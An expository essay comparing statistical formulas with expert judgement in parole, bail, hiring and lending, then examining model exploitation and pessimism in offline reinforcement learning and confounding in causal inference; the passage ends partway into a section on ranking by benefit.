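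Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells the earliest comparison Meehl found between a formula and expert judgement. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors for prisoners seeking parole in Illinois, scored each as 0 or 1 and added them up. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one offended again, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists also sorted the men. The first was right for 85% of the men predicted to succeed and 30% of those predicted to fail, and the second for 80% and 51%. With a cut-off of ten factors, Burgess's formula was right for 86% and 51%, and it gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". Burgess hoped a formula would make parole fairer, but Laufer notes that the inputs included the ethnicity and national origin of a prisoner's father.

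In later reviews, formulas usually matched or beat experts. Recht summarises two of these reviews. In 136 comparisons that William Grove and colleagues collected in 2000, the formula was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and the expert was clearly ahead in under 6%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked at 48 comparisons and found that statistics did better in 52%, the two were about even in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%.

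*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from hiring and university admissions. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and result, where 1 would be perfect.

| Result | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Job advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
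| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts always had all the information the formulas had, and often more. However, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five results under the strictest correction for overfitting. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19% of the variation in job performance (the square of 0.44), against 8% for the experts, so the relative gain is large but most of the variation between employees remains unpredicted.

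Part of the explanation is that experts do not apply their own rules consistently. Kuncel and colleagues describe a long-standing finding that a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements predicts new cases better than the expert does. An expert who gives one candidate's interview extra weight is usually mistaken, and the insights left out of the formula have close to no predictive value on average.

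Evidence on reoffending was weaker until recently. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that no existing review had directly compared risk tools with unaided judgement, and that 89% of the underlying studies had serious flaws. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled only direct comparisons, covering 45,673 judgements in 31 studies. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgement did, and the result held after allowing for risk of bias.

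Learned scores can be only slightly more accurate than human predictions. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 online volunteers short descriptions of real defendants. The volunteers predicted recidivism correctly 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use, did so 65% of the time.

### Bail in New York

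Judges in New York City decide whether to release or detain defendants by predicting whether they would fail to appear in court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) calls this kind of prediction "enormously difficult for all people". Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared the judges with a model in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the best-known study of its kind. Their data covered 758,027 release decisions for arrests made between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 74% of the defendants, and 15% of those released failed to appear.

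The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small flowcharts, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Its inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and prior record, including missed court dates. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues left out race and sex, and they set aside about 200,000 cases for a final test. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

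The model would detain more of those people, but it would also release some whom judges jailed, and nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. To get round this problem, known as selective labels, the study compared lenient judges with stricter ones. For example, a lenient judge might release 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict one 800 of 1,000. The court's rota assigns cases nearly at random, so the two judges' defendants should be alike. If the model jailed the riskiest 100 of the 900 people the lenient judge released, that would leave 800 free, as many as under the strict judge. Outcomes are on record for all 900, so the study could compare how many people in each group of 800 failed to appear.

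On this comparison, the strictest judges could have had the same reduction in missed court dates while jailing only 48% as many additional defendants. If they had jailed the same number but followed the model's ranking, the reduction would have been 76% larger. The result depends on the two sets of defendants being alike. It also applies to a model used after a lenient judge has already jailed some defendants, for reasons that may not be recorded in any file.

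The more famous numbers come from a simulation that replaced every judge with the model. Either missed court dates fell by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jailed population fell by 41.9% with no more missed court dates. The paper's abstract describes the first figure as a reduction in crime, using "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also found reductions in rearrest, including for violent crime. They assumed that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with similar recorded facts. If judges jailed some of them because of a warning sign outside the file, the true gain is smaller.

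The simulation also assumes the court follows the ranking, but real judges can overrule a score. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied another US city and found that only a small fraction of judges outperform the algorithm, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

Ashesh Rambachan used the same 758,027 decisions to test a version of the idea that New York's judges were pursuing some other aim and doing it well. The decisions of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with maximising expected utility, Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Roughly, those decisions could not have come from accurate forecasts combined with a consistent way of weighing wrongful detention against wrongful release. This finding is more cautious than the simulation's because it leaves open that the remaining judges were using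 private information sensibly.

### New Jersey's reform

New Jersey introduced the Public Safety Assessment statewide on 1 January 2017. Laufer reports that this score uses nine factors, which its developers picked using 750,000 cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions. By the state judiciary's count, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell 44%, from about 8,900 at the end of 2015 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. Liu and colleagues cite a drop of 67%, which is hard to reconcile with that count. New Jersey's judges consider the score and may depart from it, although Liu and colleagues describe the state as replacing judges' discretion with an algorithm.

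It is hard to say how much of the drop the score caused. The same reform nearly abolished money bail, allowed judges to detain the most dangerous defendants outright, set deadlines for trials and created a service to supervise people awaiting them. Police also issued more summonses, which let people go home with a court date. Any of these changes could have reduced the jail population without a score. In addition, the jail population had already fallen by about 1,700 of the total 3,900 by the end of 2016, before the reform took effect statewide.

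Liu and colleagues observe that risk tools often arrive together with wider reforms, which makes it difficult to isolate the tools' effect, and that officials who dislike a reform's goals may ignore the score. Measuring the tool's own effect would require comparison with courts that adopted the other reforms but not the score. New Jersey has no such courts, because nearly the whole state switched to the new system on one day.

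### Recht's reply

Recht accepts the evidence from Meehl onwards but thinks that statistical rules win "almost by definition", because of how researchers keep score. The argument starts by grouping people whose recorded facts, *x*, are identical. Let *n*ₓ be the number of people in a group, *q*ₓ the share of them with outcome 1, and *p*(*x*) the forecast, which must be the same for everyone in the group because it can use only *x*. If S(*p*, *y*) is the penalty for forecasting *p* when the outcome is *y*, the average penalty over all *N* people is

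S_avg = Σ (*n*ₓ/*N*) × [ *q*ₓ S(*p*(*x*), 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) S(*p*(*x*), 0) ].

The best forecast for each group then depends only on *q*ₓ and the penalty formula. With squared error, the best forecast is *q*ₓ itself. If 15 of 100 loan applicants with identical forms default, a forecast of 15% for each gives an average penalty of 0.1275, while a loan officer who forecasts 30% for each gets 0.15. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of metric determines the best procedure.

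An obvious objection is that experts notice exceptions. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. An actuarial table that doesn't account for broken legs would wrongly predict that the professor will go. Meehl replied that someone should count how often experts are right when they make such exceptions, which still judges them by their average accuracy.

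The algebra is correct, but it proves less than "almost by definition" suggests. It shows that nobody restricted to the same facts can beat the true rates, but not that a rule fitted to old cases will come close to them. Recht warns that many rules become outdated as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use unrevised for decades. The algebra also doesn't explain why crude rules outperform experts. Burgess just added up ones and zeros, and several of the formulas in Kuncel and colleagues' analysis gave every test equal weight, so nobody had tuned them to maximise the average. The experts' inconsistency was discovered empirically and doesn't follow from the algebra. New York's judges also saw and heard things that were not in the model's data, so they could have beaten it without contradicting the theorem.

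Recht is more persuasive about what the average leaves out. If only missed court dates count, a judge who releases a fairly risky defendant so that the defendant can keep her job has made a mistake. Recht argues that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no table records, and that the person affected cares about the individual result. Recht also worries that professionals who defer to software all day will lose their expertise. A defender of scores can answer that New York's judges made about 150,000 of these decisions a year, so a change of one percentage point in the average affects 1,500 people, and that discretion also produced the gap between asylum judges in Miami. This seems a good answer when the choice is between two ways of ranking people by the same risk, but comparing their accuracy cannot settle whether a court should rank people by that risk at all.

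The derivation also assumes that somebody eventually sees every outcome. Selective labels break that assumption in a bail court or a bank, where the records contain no *q*ₓ for any group that officials have always jailed or refused a loan.

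## The case for restricting decisions to what the data cover

A fitted model returns a forecast even for the kinds of applicants officials have always refused. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning want to stop an optimiser from relying freely on such forecasts. Forecasts that are too low lead to missed opportunities, but the optimiser selects for high forecasts, so its policy tends to depend on whatever the model overrates. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) argue in *MOReL* that planning in a learned model without safeguards can therefore give poor results. They propose restricting the policy to situations where the data support the model's predictions.

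### The optimiser's curse

The trouble starts even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a lender compares ten policies that would in truth earn exactly the same, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lender adopts the policy with the highest estimate. If Φ(*x*) is the probability that one error falls below *x*, the probability that all *N* errors do is Φ(*x*)ᴺ, and the largest error is on average

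*m*_N = ∫ *x* · *N* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the bell curve. This comes to 0.56 for two policies, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. So the lender overrates its chosen policy by about one and a half standard deviations when it compares ten, and by about two and a half when it compares a hundred.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) traces the name "optimizer's curse" to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. The winner's curse is a closely related effect in auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions in which the winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 averaged $10.01. It gives the general size of the effect as σ*m*_N, the spread of the errors times the factor above.

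In the lender's case the choice does no harm, because all ten policies are equally good, but it does harm when the estimates differ in reliability. Suppose one policy resembles current practice, so its value of 1 can be estimated almost exactly from the records. Ten others go well beyond the records. Each is truly worth 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of the ten scores above 1 is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82%. With a hundred such policies it is practically certain, so searching through more of them makes the decision worse.

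A model can also overestimate the value of the policy it ranks highest in less obvious ways. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which every policy has a true value of zero, but the fitted model predicts a gain from its top-ranked policy.

If the lender knew how much policies of this kind usually differ, it could pull each noisy estimate towards the average and remove the bias. But for a policy that goes far beyond the records, the corrected estimate would depend almost entirely on that prior knowledge.

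### Fireballs that never came

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an example of model exploitation from a video game. In Take Cover, a scenario built on the shooter Doom, the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

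The agent had three parts. The first, V, compressed each image into a short code. The second, M, was a recurrent network that took the code, the action and its own memory of earlier steps, and returned a probability distribution over the next code and the chance that the player would die. The distribution mixed several bell curves, so it could represent distinct futures, such as a monster firing or not firing. The third, C, was a controller that multiplied the code and M's memory by a table of weights to get an action. *World Models*, their longer paper (not the 2026 survey of that name), lists 4.4 million parameters for V, 1.7 million for M and 1,088 for C.

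Ha and Schmidhuber trained V and M on 10,000 games of random play. They then trained C entirely inside M, with an evolutionary method that tries many sets of weights and breeds new ones from the best. A setting called temperature controlled how much randomness M put into its predictions. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
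|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was nearly perfect in the model but scored 193 in the game, slightly below the 210 for random play. Scores varied so much from one game to the next that this gap could be chance, but the controller had clearly learned nothing useful from its training.

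That row only partly shows exploitation. According to *World Models*, at such a low temperature M never switched to a future in which a fireball formed, so the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have scored about 2,100. The early experiments give a better example. The controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts, and when a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. This trick does not work in the real game. The controller could find it partly because it received M's memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

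Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned model of a game. Adding randomness to the model made exploiting its errors unreliable, and the controller trained at a temperature (the randomness setting) of 1.15 solved the real game. Too much randomness made the model too hard to learn in. But they could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the real game, which someone learning from old records cannot do.

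### How small errors grow over a rollout

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a rollout, about 37% of its rollouts are still correct after 100 steps. The real figure may be lower, because a slightly wrong state can be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction less reliable.

The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh in 2002, limits the damage. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states it for rewards between 0 and 1:

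|J_model(π) − J(π)| ≤ [2γ / (1 − γ)²] × ē.

The left side is the gap between a policy's score in the model and its return in the world. On the right, ē is the model's average one-step error, measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in the world.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because it enters the bound twice. One can convert the model's predicted return into the true return by replacing the model with the real environment one step at a time. Each replacement changes the return by at most the error at that step times the return still to come, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). Summing these changes over the discounted steps contributes the second 1/(1 − γ).

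With γ at 0.99, both quantities and the largest possible return are 100, and the multiplier is 19,800. With an average error of 0.1% per step, the bound therefore allows a gap of up to 19.8. At about 0.5%, it allows a gap of 100, the largest possible.

This version is looser than necessary. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves that if the one-step error never exceeds *e* and the rewards are known, the gap is at most

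1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *e*)),

and that some worlds reach this limit. With γ at 0.99, the two bounds compare as follows:

| One-step error | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.5% | 99.0 | 33.1 |
| 1% | no limit below 100 | 49.7 |
| 5% | no limit below 100 | 83.2 |

An error of 1% per step can account for half of the largest possible return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress must come from training the model differently, because better analysis cannot remove the dependence on the horizon.

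These are worst cases, and real errors often cancel or don't matter to the task. The bound is hard to apply with a fixed set of records because ē is an average over the situations the *new* policy reaches in the model, while held-out records cover only those the behaviour policy reached. These two sets of situations can be very different, and optimising against the model can favour policies that increase the difference.

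### Penalising the unfamiliar

Two algorithms from 2020 apply this reasoning. Both leave the learned predictions unchanged and change the optimiser's reward for relying on them.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

r̃(*s*, *a*) = r̂(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*).

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, *u* is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how much that estimate reduces the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest penalised return.

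The guarantee requires *u* to be at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. It also requires λ to be large enough to cover the most that an error could cost, which is γ*r*_max/(1 − γ), or 99 times the maximum reward when γ is 0.99. A policy's penalised return is then never above its true return. It is also at most 2λε_u(π) below it, where ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of *u* along the policy's rollouts. It follows that the policy MOPO chooses, π̂, satisfies

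J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε_u(π) for every policy π.

One such π is the behaviour policy, which made the recorded decisions. The model should be fairly accurate in the situations that policy reached, so ε_u should be small and MOPO should do about as well as that policy, or better. MOPO can also match any better policy that stays where *u* is small.

Nobody has a *u* that provably meets the condition, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They train an ensemble, a set of networks fitted separately to the same data, and tune λ by hand. Each network returns a best guess and a spread for the next state, and *u* is the largest spread. The spread also includes randomness in outcomes, so MOPO can penalise a situation that is thoroughly documented but unpredictable, as the repayment of a single loan usually is. Whether any ensemble reliably indicates where it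 lacks the data to predict well is a separate dispute.

MOReL instead divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's one-step error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Any unknown action sends the rollout to an artificial state called HALT, which it can't leave and where every step earns −κ. If κ is the largest possible reward, R_max, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, entering HALT is worth −100R_max. The optimiser can't exploit the model's bad predictions for unknown pairs, because the rollout never uses them.

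Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this altered model can exceed its true return by at most

[2R_max/(1 − γ)] × *D*₀ + [2γR_max/(1 − γ)²] × α,

where *D*₀ is the model's error about the starting state. The second term is the simulation lemma again, with α as the error, and it no longer matters how wrong the model is about unknown actions. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the regret of the chosen policy is at most

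[2R_max/(1 − γ)] × E[γᵀ],

where T is the number of steps before the best possible policy first does something unknown. If that happens at step 500, the limit is only about 1.3R_max. At step 100 it is 73R_max. If the best policy starts with an unknown action, the limit is 200R_max, the whole range of possible returns, and the guarantee is empty.

Better engineering cannot remove this kind of loss. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in some environments, every method that learns only from the records falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows with the share of time that policy spends in situations the records don't cover.

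MOReL's practical version trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the action counts as unknown. This measures disagreement, which fits epistemic uncertainty better than MOPO's predicted spread does, but the threshold is another number to tune and replaces the guarantee that the theorem needs. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the code released for MOReL has no HALT state and uses a significantly different penalty from the one in the paper. The published scores are therefore weak evidence for the exact construction in the theorem, but researchers still use it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it enters an unknown region and gives it zero reward from then on, a milder penalty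 than MOReL's.

The usual test is D4RL, in which simulated figures learn to run or hop from recordings of varying quality. Scores are scaled so that random movement gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table gives selected results from the two papers. "Medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy, "replay" recordings contain everything a policy did while training, and "medium-expert" recordings usually combine those of a half-trained and a fully trained policy.

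| Recordings | Copying the data | Learned model, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, replay | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Walker, replay | 11.3 | 22.2 | 39.0 | 49.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |

MOPO beat the same method without a penalty on 11 of the 12 sets of recordings. In separate experiments, Kidambi and colleagues saw exploitation develop over time. Without safeguards, policies for three of the four simulated figures improved at first, then quickly got worse after a few hundred further rounds of optimisation, whereas with MOReL they kept improving.

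The last row is the exception. Half of its recordings came from an expert, and simply copying them scored 111.9, while MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which considers MOPO for choosing doses, also criticises it for often failing to recover expert performance present in the data. In theory, MOPO should do about as well as the behaviour policy. When it doesn't, the fault is probably in *u* or λ.

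A policy can stay within what the data support without copying the people who made the records. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a two-legged figure called HalfCheetah running, and rewarded the new policy for jumping as well. Under the new reward, the best recorded run scored 1,809, and methods that kept the policy's actions close to the recorded ones scored no higher than 1,070. The unpenalised model reached 2,971, and MOPO reached 4,017. The model had learned enough about the figure's body from running to predict some movements accurately even though no recording contained them.

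### The dissent over pessimism

Some researchers think penalties are too restrictive. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) starts with a choice between two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. If the penalty is large enough, the policy will always play that machine, however good the other one is.

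A Bayesian policy maximises its average return over the second machine's possible payout rates. Suppose every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely and there are 100 plays. Always playing the first machine wins 50 times on average. Trying the second machine ten times and then staying with whichever looks better wins about 60. Compared with always playing the first machine, this strategy wins five fewer times on average if the second machine never pays, and about 40 more if it pays 90% of the time.

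Their algorithm, NEUBAY, extends this idea to longer tasks. It trains 100 networks and treats each as a possible world. Each rollout takes place in one of these worlds, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer which world it is in from what happens and adjust. NEUBAY does not penalise uncertainty.

Dropping the penalty exposes another source of over-optimism. Like Dreamer 4, NEUBAY ends each rollout, here after H steps, with an estimate, *Q*, of the reward still to come:

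predicted return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹*r*_H + γᴴ*Q*.

Errors in *Q* tend to be upward because the policy favours actions that *Q* overrates. With γ at 0.99, a five-step rollout keeps 95% of that error and a 256-step rollout keeps under 8%, so Ni and colleagues use rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. The usual practice is to limit rollouts to a few steps to stop the errors described by the simulation lemma from building up.

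Ni and colleagues manage this partly with layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network. Without it, predicted states in one test grew out of control after around ten steps. They also end a rollout once the networks disagree with each other more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. NEUBAY therefore still uses the recorded data to limit how far it relies on its model, even though it does not lower rewards where the model is uncertain. When Ni and colleagues tightened the cut-off to make rollouts short, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

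The benchmark results are mixed. On 12 D4RL running and hopping datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 and the best conservative method 83.6. The gap was much wider on maze tasks, at 28.8 against 64.9. NEUBAY set a new record on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

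Ni and colleagues also tried adding a penalty back. A small one made almost no difference to the D4RL average, while the largest lowered it to 57.4. But on the medium Hopper data, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54 to 106. These results count against heavy pessimism as a default, but they give no general reason to abandon it, and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical. They also tuned settings for each dataset by performance in the true environment, which is common in this field, but a hospital or a bank could not do that without trying the policies on people.

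In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report better scores with PSPO, a method they call "pessimism-free". PSPO keeps ten learned models and weights each in proportion to exp(−βF), where F measures how badly the model's predictions fit the algorithm's current value estimates. It then samples models by these weights to generate rollouts. The weights add no new evidence about the world, since they measure only how well the models agree with the algorithm's own estimates.

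PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for the next best method, and came first on 13. Lin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 for the difference, which matches a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. Small leads between papers also deserve caution because reported scores for the same method can differ widely. Kidambi and colleagues put MOPO's D4RL average at 36.6, while Ni and colleagues later put it at 70.3.

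"Pessimism-free" also needs a qualification. PSPO doesn't penalise uncertainty, but its objective subtracts

α × KL[π ‖ μ]

at every step, where μ is the behaviour policy and KL measures how far the new policy departs from it. Dreamer 4 uses a similar device. When Lin and colleagues removed this term, scores fell on every dataset they list, by 5% in the mildest case and 79% in the worst. The best-scoring opponent of pessimism in this dispute thus still holds its policy close to the recorded decisions.

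The right amount of caution may depend on what happens after training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied policies that can keep learning while in use. Pessimistic policies did better when the task stayed the same, and optimistic ones adapted better when it changed. Its proposed method trains a pool of both kinds and chooses among them as results come in.

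### What caution costs when good actions are rare

A penalty for thin data applies to good and bad actions alike. The lender from earlier earns £100 − £500*p* on a loan with default probability *p*. Of its 6,000 approved applicants, 12 had an unusual combination of income, postcode and borrowing history. Suppose one of them defaulted. The estimated default rate is then 8.3% and the estimated profit is £58 a loan, with a standard error of £40. Suppose also that another 1,200 approved applicants shared a common combination and 15% of them defaulted. Their estimated profit is £25 a loan, with a standard error of £5.

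A lender that subtracts two standard errors from each profit estimate will approve the common group, whose penalised profit is about £15, and refuse the rare group, whose penalised profit is −£21. The rare group looks more profitable, but the lender refuses it because its officers seldom approved anyone like those applicants. If the lender made 12 more loans to the rare group and one borrower defaulted, the penalty would drop to £56 and the policy would begin approving the group. Under the penalty, the lender never makes those loans, so it never collects that evidence. MOReL's strict cutoff would have the same effect if 12 records were too few for the group to count as known.

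The penalty may still be right. If the true default rate in the rare group is 35%, the lender loses £75 on each loan, and 12 records cannot rule that out with much confidence. But the calculation leaves out the effect on applicants. Refusing costs the lender nothing in this model, so pessimism always favours refusal, and the applicants suffer for the lender's ignorance. A doctor choosing between two poorly documented treatments has no equivalent safe option, and a penalty may apply to both.

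Nor does the penalty guard against a confounder, such as a relative's unrecorded help, because it responds only to how thin the data are.

Under the Bayesian alternative, the lender would make some loans to the rare group and learn from the results. But each loan takes a year to show its result, and a default harms the borrower as well as the lender. NEUBAY's advantage depends on adapting after deployment, so a lender that fixes its rule in advance loses that advantage.

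Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results that judge whether the records are adequate using a coverage coefficient, which grows as the new policy spends more of its time in situations that are rare in the data. The larger the coefficient, the more records are needed for a given accuracy. When the policy relies on something the data never contain, the coefficient is infinite, and consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Steier advises organisations with poor coverage to report a range for a policy's value and hold off deploying it until they have more data. A lender that holds off will keep refusing the applicants it has always refused, but it can get more data about them only by lending to some of them.

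## The case that records cannot show what an action would do

Even plentiful records of an action can mislead people about its effect. A model fitted to them learns what followed the action when people chose it, and their reasons for choosing it often affect the outcome too. Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with separating an action's effects from whatever else accompanies it, therefore object to using such a model to guide decisions. Liu and colleagues argue that an institution that adopts a predictive model is changing its policy, and should design and test the model accordingly. They complain that developers test most such systems for accuracy, while nobody is accountable for whether people end up better off.

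### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients with the same illness, half severe cases and half mild. Its doctors treat most of the severe patients and few of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

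Treatment helps both severe and less severe cases. Yet 33% of all treated patients die, against 20% of the untreated, because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severe cases to begin with. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and severity is the confounder that causes it. If the records don't include severity, a model fitted to them will predict that treatment raises the risk of death, and a policy optimised against that model will withhold treatment from everyone.

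Causal researchers write do(*a*) for an action imposed on everybody, as opposed to one that somebody chose case by case. If the recorded facts X include every confounder, then

P(Y = 1 | do(*a*)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | *a*, *x*) × P(*x*),

where the sum runs over the possible values of X. Half the patients are severe, so treating everyone would give a death rate of ½ × 40% + ½ × 5%, or 22.5%. Treating nobody would give ½ × 60% + ½ × 10%, or 35%. The model without severity predicts 20% if nobody gets the treatment, so the hospital would expect 40 deaths among 200 patients and get 70. Its doctors, left alone, had 53. Held-out records would have given no warning, since about 20% of the untreated patients in those would have died too.

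### Conditions for learning an effect from records

Let Y(*a*) be the outcome a person would have under action *a*, whether or not they received it. Learning effects from records requires that there is no unrecorded confounder: among people with the same recorded facts, the choice of action must be unrelated to Y(*a*). It also requires overlap,

P(A = *a* | X = *x*) > 0,

for every action of interest and every kind of case.

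Deleting the severity column breaks the rule against unrecorded confounders, with the results above. If the column were kept but the doctors had treated all 100 severe patients, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and the model would have to extrapolate from the mild ones. Treatment lowers the death rate of mild patients by five percentage points, so a formula that assumes the same effect for everyone would predict that 45% of severe patients die without treatment, when the true figure is 60%.

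The two conditions tend to conflict. If doctors strictly follow a protocol based on recorded facts, there can be no unrecorded confounder, but there is also no overlap, because every patient of a given kind gets the same treatment. If they treat two patients with identical files differently, the reason may be chance or the habits of whoever was on duty, but it may also be something unrecorded about the patient that affects the outcome.

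Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider unrecorded confounders almost inevitable when nobody knows exactly how past decisions were made. Clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, little of which is recorded. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital. The resulting bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions a hidden factor affects. For instance, a 10% error at each of 20 decisions compounds to a factor of 6.7. Namkoong and colleagues get useful limits on the error by assuming that the hidden factor affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival, after which staff follow standard protocols.

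*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of a diabetes model that describes patients only by their blood sugar. Guidelines recommend different treatments depending on kidney function, which also affects how the patient's health develops, so it becomes a hidden confounder when the model leaves it out. The analyst sets a limit, Λ, on how far a hidden factor could multiply or divide the odds of treatment, and the paper's method calculates the worst case within that limit.

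In the invented hospital, the overall odds of treatment are even. If Λ is as low as 1.65, a hidden factor could account for all of the treatment's apparent harm, and severity actually multiplies or divides the odds by four. An analyst who knew this would not use those records as grounds for stopping the treatment. But someone has to choose Λ by judgement, because the records contain no direct evidence about an unrecorded factor.

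### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known real case comes from records of pneumonia patients collected in 1989. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each risk factor, so a person can see what each one contributes. With the other recorded factors held equal, the odds of dying were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease, and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. Other kinds of model showed the same pattern.

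In the 1990s, researchers fitted models to hospital records to help decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. One prediction from these records was that patients with asthma were low-risk. Hospitals treated these patients intensively, often sending them straight to intensive care, and they may also have sought help sooner because they already had trouble breathing. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, but asthma itself does not protect against pneumonia. A system that sent patients with asthma home as low-risk would have taken away the care that made them low-risk.

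In the same records, patients with blood creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney trouble, also had a lower adjusted risk of death. Lengerich and colleagues warn that a system optimised to reduce predicted risk might withhold treatment to keep a patient's creatinine high, or even try to raise it. This would be model exploitation, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the model's error.

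### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Institutions with scarce help to give often offer it to the people at highest risk. The benefit of an action for people with recorded facts *x* is a different quantity, the gap between two risks:

benefit(*x*) = P(Y = 1 | do(no action), *x*) − P(Y = 1 | do(action), *x*).

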